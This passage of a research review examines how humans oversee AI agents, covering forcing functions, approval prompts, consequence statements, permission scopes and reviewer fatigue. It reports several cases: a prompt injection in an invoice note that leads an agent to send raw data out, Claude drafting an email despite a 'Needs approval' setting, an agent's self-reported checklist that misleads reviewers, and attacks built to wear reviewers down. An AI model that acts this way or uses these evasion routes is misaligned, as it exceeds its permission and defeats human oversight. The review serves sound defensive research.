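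*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a step that software could enforce. Doctors and medical students worked through ten cases designed to mislead them. After each case, half of them had to complete an on-screen checklist called SLOW before they could continue. They had to consider whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be.

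The checklist group solved an average of 2.8 cases and the control group 3.1. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, so the checklist may have helped slightly but probably didn't help much. It also didn't significantly slow people down. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants clicked through it.

Only 76 of the 300 people who started the trial gave usable answers, which is a serious weakness. In separate interviews, doctors and students who used SLOW while thinking aloud liked it and seemed to reason more carefully. But explaining each thought to a researcher may have made them more careful anyway.

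### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI suggestions in an experiment with 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavor. They made both choices from lists of about ten.

A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. The researchers designed it to be wrong for a quarter of the meals. In those cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

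The researchers compared ordinary designs with three forcing designs. The ordinary designs showed people the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one version added a note when the AI was unsure. In the first forcing design, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

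| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Followed the AI on which ingredient to remove | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made both choices correctly | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All meals** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made both choices correctly | 17% | 35% | 33% |

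The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI for the choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points. But people without AI did far better on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the loss caused by the wrong suggestions.

The forcing designs also didn't improve performance across all the meals. If people did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, they probably did a little worse when it was right. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people removed the correct ingredient about 72 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 percent with the forcing designs. This is a rough calculation, and the gap could be due to chance.

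If the gap is real, it matters more for AI agents, which are right much more often than this simulated AI. Suppose 10 suggestions in 1,000 are wrong. At the rates in the experiment, forcing functions would lead reviewers to give about 2 more correct answers on the wrong suggestions and about 50 fewer on the right ones. That could still be worthwhile if each mistake would destroy a database and each unnecessary refusal would waste a minute, but it would do more harm than good for routine edits.

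### Who liked the forcing designs, and who benefited?

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the detailed results are less clear. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but did not find the task any harder. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, though these differences could be due to chance.

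The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that the people who performed best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system least. This correlation may mean that effective designs are unpleasant, but people who catch an AI making mistakes also have a good reason to trust it less.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a high and a low half. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the rate of removing the right ingredient from 8 to 29 percent in the high half and from 9 to 26 percent in the low half. Their effect on getting both choices right differed more between the halves. That rate rose from 2 to 11 percent in the high half and from 3 to 6 percent in the low half, where the change was not significant.

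The people who enjoyed thinking seem to have benefited more, although a significant result in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ. The high half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the low half showed no such dislike. A company that relied on feedback from its most thoughtful reviewers might therefore remove a step that was helping them.

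### Could the three designs work at an approval gate?

It is difficult for a reviewer to choose the next step before seeing the agent's proposal, because there may be many reasonable steps and the reviewer has little chance of predicting the exact command. It would be more practical to ask which database or folder the task should affect, then show the proposed action. A reviewer who has just answered "staging" has a better chance of noticing that the command would change production.

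A forced delay is easy to build, but 30 seconds on each of 100 prompts would add 50 minutes to a developer's day, and the developer could spend that time in another window. In the security experiments on delayed dialogs, longer waits didn't make people more selective.

The reviewer has to see the action to judge it, so the design that hides the suggestion doesn't transfer directly. But the program could hide the agent's explanation until the reviewer has looked at the command. Croskerry and colleagues mention that some emergency doctors have a similar habit of not reading the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves. Hiding the explanation could help when the agent has misunderstood the task, since the explanation will usually contain the same misunderstanding. A reviewer who can't read shell commands may have nothing else to go on, though.

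### Do these designs make people think, or just stop them?

The waiting design required no reasoning, yet Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. The experiment included so few wrong suggestions that it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, people may mainly have needed an interruption, and what they had to do during it may hardly have mattered.

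Jessica Hullman, writing on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, describes feeling disappointed by this kind of research and wanting to ask whether "all you have to do is interrupt people". Hullman accepts that the problems are important and the studies may be rigorous, but doubts how much we can learn from them. If a brief interruption fixes a decision, the person probably wasn't deliberating, and the result offers little insight into how to help someone who was.

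Hullman expects the harder problems to involve people who already reason deliberately, but from mistaken beliefs or intuitions. The programmers who carefully ran the wrong checks on an agent's code are an example. If they had been stopped and asked to think, they would probably have run the same checks again. Hullman also warns that a story about a small nudge with a big effect can hide the different reasons people are careless.

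But Hullman also thinks it is better to credit a gain to the interruption that caused it than to the new explanation or chart that came with it. A comment below the post, apparently also by Hullman, suggests using forcing functions as a baseline. A simple interruption would show how much can be gained from attention alone, and researchers could then test whether a more elaborate design adds anything.

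A company that wants to ask reviewers three questions about every risky command should compare the questions with both an ordinary approval prompt and a blank pause of the same length. If reviewers catch just as many bad commands after the pause, the questions aren't adding anything beyond the delay.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now present a plan before they start a long task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on such plans in an online experiment with 214 people. Each participant worked on five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. An AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. In three tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan and carried it over into the draft. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

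Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then clicked "Proceed". A second group had to pick at least one step of the plan and identify an assumption the AI had made there, either from a list or in their own words. A third group had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group did both. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

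These questions come closer than the meal experiment did to making people produce an argument. None of that experiment's three designs asked people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe it as requiring this.

Interviews from the experiment show how a question about assumptions can help. One participant had skimmed the AI's analysis of product reviews and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to one step of the plan and realized that it seemed to depend on information that wasn't in the material. The questions also led other participants to return to steps and source documents they had skipped.

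People who answered questions about assumptions missed planted errors significantly less often than people who answered "what if" questions. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions, only a "Proceed" button. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which says the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" without increasing the mental effort of the task.

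The paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret. It reports a statistical model of accuracy, meaning whether people correctly judged if the AI's work contained an error. The model adjusts for differences between tasks and participants.

| Group | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions | 1 (best) | 33% |
| Both sets of questions | 2 | 42% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% |
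| "What if" | 4 (worst) | 58% |

The adjusted order is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one. Taken literally, the result means that the questions about assumptions more than halved the odds of a correct judgment compared with no questions. The abstract doesn't mention this.

One possible explanation is that the model counted wrong judgments as right ones and vice versa. The model also reverses the order of the tasks. People were less accurate on tasks with planted errors in the unadjusted results but more accurate on them in the model. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent, which would make sense if the model's percentages were really error rates. In that case, the model's results would favor questions about assumptions.

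Even then, the most important comparison, between the assumptions group and the group with no questions, would remain uncertain. The two groups differ clearly in one of the appendix's tests (p = 0.002) but not in another (p = 0.33). Until someone resolves these contradictions or repeats the experiment, a company shouldn't adopt questions about assumptions based on this paper alone.

The study offers little evidence that people prefer the less effective "what if" questions. The abstract states that users found these questions more helpful, but in the experiment the helpfulness ratings for each set alone did not differ significantly, and people rated the two sets together as most helpful. Of the 12 people interviewed, six preferred the questions about assumptions and four preferred "what if".

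If forcing questions do work, plan approval may be a good place to ask them. A developer might see one plan for every fifty commands, so spending a minute on questions at each plan would take much less time than doing so at each command. Claude Code users already reject plans much more often than they refuse individual commands, though often for reasons unrelated to safety.

But a reviewer can examine a plan well and still miss what the agent does afterward. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the draft always followed the plan, so participants never had to notice a departure from it. Mitchell and colleagues noted that experienced developers tend to trust the plan, so they may not look for departures. A reviewer could question every assumption in a plan to "clean up unused test data" and approve it, and the agent could then pick the wrong database. Dangerous actions would still need a check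 just before the agent carries them out.

### Giving people only part of the explanation

Another approach is to leave gaps in the AI's explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All of them received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one, or none.

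People relied less on wrong suggestions when they had a partial explanation than when they had none, and least when they had a full one. Partial explanations are meant to make people think by leaving gaps. If that were what mattered most, they should have worked best. The results fit a simpler account, that people caught more errors because they had more information.

The experiments give designers a reason not to hide useful facts from reviewers just to make them work harder, but they don't show that longer explanations always help. In the meal experiment, people had a full explanation from the start and still followed most of the wrong suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

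*AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 people's judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs did particularly badly with people with a low need for cognition. This fits Hullman's concern, because someone who doesn't know how to assess the risk may not do any better after a second look.

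There is much less evidence for coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a forcing function when a programmer accepts an agent's code, aimed at periods when the programmer already knows what to do and is using the AI to do it faster. The recommendation relies on the meal experiment and on a study of 20 programmers who used an earlier tool that suggested code as they typed. According to the guide, nobody has tested whether the finding from the programmer study applies to changes made by autonomous agents. Programmers working fast are probably the most likely to accept code without reading it, but they are also likely to resent the interruption most.

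### A sentence of justification, a hundred times

None of these experiments can show whether a forcing step keeps working after many repetitions. In the meal experiment, people used each design for 13 questions, including one for practice, and saw only three wrong suggestions. Ghosh and colleagues gave people five tasks, and O'Sullivan and Schofield gave them ten cases. A developer can face more approval requests than that in a morning. The phone study of app warnings, by contrast, lasted three weeks, long enough for the students to become much less careful.

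A forcing step, such as requiring a sentence of justification, could become less effective over time. Suppose a company makes its developers type a reason before they approve any change to a database, and an AI agent is adding a feature that shows customers when their orders will arrive.

| Prompt | What the agent proposes | What the developer types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | Add a column to the orders table in staging | "Adds an empty delivery-date column in staging. No existing code uses it." |
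| 20th | Add a column to the customers table in staging | "Adds a column in staging for the delivery feature." |
| 100th | Delete a column from the orders table in production | "Database change needed for the delivery feature." |

To write the first sentence, the developer has to find out which table and database the command will change, and check whether any code depends on the column. By the twentieth prompt, the developer no longer checks the code. The hundredth sentence would fit almost any command in the project, so the developer can paste it without reading the prompt. The program accepts all three sentences because it checks only that the box isn't empty.

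The developer has a strong incentive to paste a stock sentence instead of checking each change. If checking a change and writing a specific sentence takes 40 seconds, a hundred prompts take more than an hour. Pasting takes two seconds per prompt, or a little over three minutes in total.

Stricter rules for the text wouldn't help much. Developers will meet a ten-word minimum with longer stock sentences and get around a ban on repeats by changing a word or two. The company could have an AI model grade the sentences, but a developer who is already using a language model can easily have it write them. The hospital doctors who rushed through a mandatory pain assessment left inaccurate records even without such help.

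A one-sentence written justification may work better if someone will read it. Croskerry and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew they would have to justify their answers performed better than people who thought their answers were anonymous. A company could have a senior engineer read a few justifications each week and discuss the vague ones with their writers. The engineer's time is also limited, so this is realistic only if the company requires justifications for just a few serious actions. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest saving the most effective forcing designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

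Another option is a question whose answer software can check. Before showing the hundredth command, the program could ask which database the developer expects it to change, then compare the answer with the command's actual target. A developer who has typed "staging" 99 times will probably type it again, and the program will block the command because its target is production. The same habit that made the written justification useless would reveal the developer's mistake here. But the program can check only facts it can look up, not whether the developer is right that nobody needs the column anymore.

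## What should the reviewer be shown?

A reviewer who reads every word of a prompt can still approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. Forcing the reviewer to stop and think doesn't solve this, because the reviewer still lacks that information. In some of the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

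### A permitted e-mail with a forbidden attachment

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

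The problem with e-mailing this file to the auditor is how the agent made it, several steps earlier. A reviewer could study the request for ten minutes without finding anything wrong, because the agent is allowed to send e-mail, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Making the reviewer retype the auditor's address wouldn't help, since the address is correct.

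Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. In a local violation, such as a message to a forbidden recipient, the request itself contains the evidence.

### Four versions of the prompt

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to find out what reviewers need to see, and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests from an agent handling e-mail, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

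The conventional prompt had only a short description of the action. The next version added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last version contained the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant ones in a statement of what the action would do.

| Interface | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
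| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

People shown the consequence statement refused 37 more violations than people shown the conventional prompt, but only 7 more legitimate requests. So they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They also answered 82 percent of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 57 percent. But they found the task much more demanding, as did people shown the full log.

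Most of the improvement came from the added information. Organizing it into a statement probably helped too, but may have done nothing. With only 20 people per interface, a few careless volunteers in the log group could account for much of the difference between 39 and 29 approvals. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced approvals of violations by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

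The statement also saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log. The evidence for this saving is slightly stronger, though the interval comes very close to zero. Even if the two displays were equally safe, the time saved would be a reason to prefer the statement.

The statement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram of where the file came from might work better.

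### What the statement contains

The interface quotes the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, and the program checks again if any of these change after the review. It also shows the combined consequence of the pending action and the relevant earlier steps. It links each claim to the recorded events behind it and marks where evidence is missing.

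In the invoice case, the statement begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer then reads that the e-mail would send this file to the approved auditor. Nothing in the statement identifies this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction to send totals only.

These facts come from a record of the agent's tool calls, not from the agent's description of them, because the planted instructions that made the agent copy the rows could also make it describe the file as a summary. To trace a file's origins, the program assumes that the file may contain something from everything the agent read to make it. This makes the program less likely to miss a source, but it traces a file of totals to the raw rows just as it would a copy of them. The reviewer may therefore have to open the linked event to see whether the agent added the rows up or copied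 them.

### Trying the command first

A record of earlier steps is less useful when the danger is inside a script that hasn't run yet. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a common command for deleting old build files and rebuilding a program. As with "npm test", what the command does depends on the project's own files, so it deletes only old build files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

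The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and reports what happened. It keeps the result if the approver allows the command and restores the snapshot otherwise. In one case, the agent proposed running a script that was supposed to check which other software a project needed. Caper's report showed that the script had read a file of passwords and tried to connect to the internet.

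Of 102 test tasks with harmful behavior hidden inside a tool, 7.8 percent ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Predicting a command's effects without running it also reduced harm, but didn't reduce the number of harmless commands blocked.

The approver in these tests was an AI model, so the results don't show how well people would use the reports. The report on the script was 3.4 kilobytes, about a page of text, compared with 165 kilobytes for the raw record. That is still a lot to read before every command. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so a reviewer approving an e-mail would still need to know where the attachment came from.

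### When the summary is wrong

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment saw correct consequence statements, but in practice a program would have to find the consequences itself. In a separate test, the researchers' program detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and reported too little evidence to judge the other 6. When the records lacked some of the agent's activity, the program detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69.

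Describing technical tools in everyday language can also introduce errors. Yan had a language model label tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something. Rules that used these labels to forbid one kind of action would have failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have covered. A reviewer who relied on such labels would sometimes get a clear but wrong description.

Hossain and colleagues warn that a consequence summary is "a new point of trust". If the summary is confident but wrong, reviewers may accept it as automatically as they used to click "Yes". The researchers haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error.

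Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, came closer to testing this. They ran three studies, with 12 people in each, on the traces that people use to check an agent's work, which list its steps with explanations and screenshots. In the first study, the agent compared the price of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

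The second study compared ways of summarizing the trace. People recognized the agent's wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65 percent of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can easily give that impression, because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the price.

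For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this with the trace alone.

| | Trace alone | With linked checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few participants, none of these differences is certain. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for false confidence only just excludes it. But the false confidence has a plausible cause. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, participants saw a green check mark next to it.

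*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern in a study of 14 people checking the work of web agents. Only about a quarter of the agents' steps mattered for checking the answer, so the researchers built a display that picked out the relevant web pages and let people use them. On tasks they got right, people took an average of 130 seconds with the display and 168 without it. Their accuracy rose from 75 to 82 percent, which could be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, but not that the steps were correct.

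In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they saw the consequence statement than when they saw the log. The statements were correct, which may explain the result. If so, we can learn little from it about how people would respond to statements the program gets wrong.

Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict can reduce this risk. Explanations alone aren't a reliable safeguard. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to make people follow an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

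In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check factual claims, showing different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. They analyzed 280 claims on which the AI was unsure. One group saw search results and quotations from web pages, but not the AI's verdict. This evidence raised people's accuracy from 71 to 79 percent when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64 and 62 percent). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

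This supports Hossain and colleagues' decision to leave out a verdict, although a consequence statement still involves more interpretation than a quotation does. The benefit of evidence may also fade. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the fullest display, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced it.

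### How much does "yes" allow?

Reviewers also need to know how far their permission extends and whether the agent will ask again. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They conclude that the commercial products often force people to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely see or control.

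Some settings were also misleading. Michael and Roesner set the creation of e-mail drafts in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it claimed that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who chose this setting would reasonably expect a prompt and, without one, might assume that no draft had been created.

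In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, permission to delete files granted in a session still applied when the user reopened it, and the researchers found no way to revoke it in the app. OpenAI's Codex had a clearly labeled switch for AI review, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Companies change these products often, so some of these details may be out of date.

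The research proposals have different gaps. Twelve of the 21 make rules easier to write, for example by accepting ordinary language, but none combines this with precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgment. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that shows what a permission covers. Before an agent e-mails a financial report, the user can usually choose "Allow" or "Always Allow", and the second may cover any file and any recipient. Their prompt lets the user choose which files the agent may attach and who may receive them.

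Sixteen people tried both kinds of prompt. They granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them, and 15 preferred the new prompt. This shows that people will use narrower options, but not that they will choose the right ones. A lasting permission to send reports to the auditor could still let the invoice rows through. Li and colleagues' system can block such a transfer, but only if the user has anticipated the danger and forbidden it in advance.

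### What does better evidence cost?

Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were violations. If violations were rare, reviewers would probably miss more of them, as people did in the visual searches, and would spend almost all of the extra reading time on harmless requests.

The table shows the estimated time required, assuming people would make the same errors and take the same median time if only 1 request in 500 were a violation.

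| Compared with the conventional prompt | Extra time per decision | Extra time per additional violation stopped, if half are violations | Same, if 1 in 500 is a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact arguments | 7.1 seconds | 2 minutes | 8.5 hours |
| Full log | 22.3 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 13.8 hours |
| Consequence statement | 16.9 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 7.6 hours |

At the lower rate, reviewers using the consequence statement would also refuse about 94 more legitimate requests for each additional violation they stopped. This estimate depends on a difference of only seven refusals in the experiment, so the true number could be much lower. Still, when nearly every request is harmless, even slightly more cautious reviewers will refuse many legitimate requests.

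Better evidence can therefore help a mandatory review prevent more harm, but it takes more of the reviewer's time. The program that produces the consequence statements added only 24 milliseconds per check, so nearly all of the delay is reading and thinking. Seventeen extra seconds on each of 100 routine prompts would add about 28 minutes to a developer's day, but the same delay would hardly be noticeable for a single e-mail with a company's invoices attached.

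## How often should an agent stop for a person?

An agent that stops less often leaves its reviewer more time for each decision, but more of its actions run without review. The best number of stops therefore depends on how quickly the reviewer tires and how well software can pick out the actions worth showing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats attention as a limited resource that every prompt uses up, and simulates different ways of allocating it.

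### A reviewer who tires

Turan's formula for the reviewer's reliability is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

n is the number of actions the person has reviewed so far, and r(n) is the chance that they stop a dangerous action at that point. C is their capacity, the number of actions they can review before fatigue begins. "Max" means the larger of the two values in the brackets. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review number C. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20 percent, where it stays.

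Suppose C is 25 and an agent proposes 100 actions, of which numbers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 are dangerous. The agent escalates all 100, meaning it sends each one to a person for approval.

| Dangerous action | Reviews beyond capacity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Number 30 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Number 50 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Number 70 | 45 | 0.2 |
| Number 90 | 65 | 0.2 |

The reviewer stops 2.8 dangerous actions on average, so 2.2 of the 5 get through (44 percent).

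Now suppose a filter escalates only 25 actions, including four of the five dangerous ones. This is within the reviewer's capacity, so they stop all four. Only the dangerous action that the filter missed gets through, which is 20 percent of the total. The reviewer does a quarter of the work, and fewer than half as many dangerous actions get through.

This result depends on a good filter and a reviewer who tires quickly. The next table changes one of these at a time.

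| Situation | Dangers let through if the agent escalates all 100 | If it escalates 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 2.2 | 1 |
| The filter finds only three of the five dangers | 2.2 | 2 |
| The filter finds only two | 2.2 | 3 |
| Reliability falls by 0.5 points per review, not 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Capacity is 60 reviews, not 25 | 0.8 | 1 |

Showing the reviewer every action is safer when the filter is poor or the reviewer's fatigue is mild. A tired reviewer still has some chance of stopping a dangerous action that the filter would have let through without review.

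### Turan's own results

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions by a programming agent. An AI model scored the risk of each action from 0 to 100, and the simulated reviewer saw those that scored at or above a threshold. The share of actions sent to the reviewer is the escalation rate. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
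| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A company shouldn't adopt these rates as targets. Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labeled 83 of the 125 actions, about two-thirds, as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Most agents propose a far smaller share of dangerous actions, so escalating 64 percent of their actions would mostly send reviewers harmless ones.

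The best rates are also high partly because the formula never lets the simulated reviewer's reliability fall below 20 percent. When C is 10, the best rate means 80 reviews, but reliability reaches that minimum by the 50th. More reviews can't further tire the reviewer, who still has a one-in-five chance of stopping a dangerous action. Real people, however, may stop reviewing altogether. Zhong and colleagues describe users who turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

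Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says so. The conclusion that more oversight can be less safe follows from that choice, so the simulation isn't evidence that this happens with real people. Other curves are also plausible. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which simulated people who improve during a short warm-up and then decline along an S-shaped curve. In its examples, reliability starts at 80 or 90 percent and never falls below 50. The paper also assumes that people recover only between sessions, so it can't estimate the value of a break during one.

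Turan also found that language models acting as reviewers often disagreed about which actions were risky. Turan had told them to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The disagreement may reflect these instructions more than how much human reviewers would disagree.

### When fresh reviewers miss most dangers

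The formula's least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Even the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation catches 20 percent, more than the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught early in their sessions.

Suppose the reviewer in the worked example performs like those testers, stopping 17 percent of dangerous actions up to the 50th prompt and 5 percent after that. If the agent escalates everything, 4.39 of the 5 dangerous actions get through, compared with 4.32 with the good filter. The filter cuts the number of prompts by three-quarters but adds almost no safety, because the reviewer misses most dangerous commands even in the first 50 prompts.

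The filter helps more when reviewers are more capable. If they stop 60 percent of dangerous actions when fresh, and fatigue lowers that rate by the same proportion as for Turan's reviewer, the filter cuts the share that gets through from 66 to 52 percent. There is therefore little point in limiting how often reviewers are asked before checking that they can recognize a dangerous action when they are paying attention.

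Yan's experiment comes closest to testing whether people do better when asked less often. A second group, of 44 people, decided on only ten of the 18 actions, because an AI model had already approved eight necessary ones. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for the group that decided on every action, but blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, compared with 59.6 percent.

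The difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that fewer prompts helped. Turan's formula wouldn't predict a benefit in such a short task either, unless capacity was below 18.

A third group in Yan's experiment set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask. People in this group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that saw every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, yet when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach, perhaps because they felt that setting the rules had already made them safe. This design reduced the number of prompts without improving people's answers to the ones that remained.

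### Tiring a reviewer on purpose

If reviewers do tire, an attacker can exploit their fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An attacker who can influence an agent could make it propose a long series of harmless actions, followed by a harmful one.

Turan simulated this attack on a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the agent escalated 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it escalated 26 percent, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Escalating less means the attacker needs more harmless actions, but it doesn't prevent the attack, which succeeded about 80 percent of the time under either policy once there were 250.

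A company could also limit how much any one person reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In all three cases, the extra actions wait for review. If the system approved them automatically, an attacker could get actions approved without review just by exceeding the limit. The company also has to find out what its reviewers can handle, since nobody has measured C for people who review agents' actions.

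### When to check a long task

During a long task, a person can check the agent's work so far as well as approve its next action. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates when these checks save the most time.

The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a hotel or editing an image. People usually followed the same cycle. They confirmed whether the result was what they wanted, and if it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the start. They then corrected the agent, which had to redo the work from the first wrong step. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

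Frequent checks interrupt people, while rare ones let an early error spoil everything after it. To find the best balance, Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time needed to finish a task. Suppose the person has confirmed the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) × B(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + B(m − 1)]

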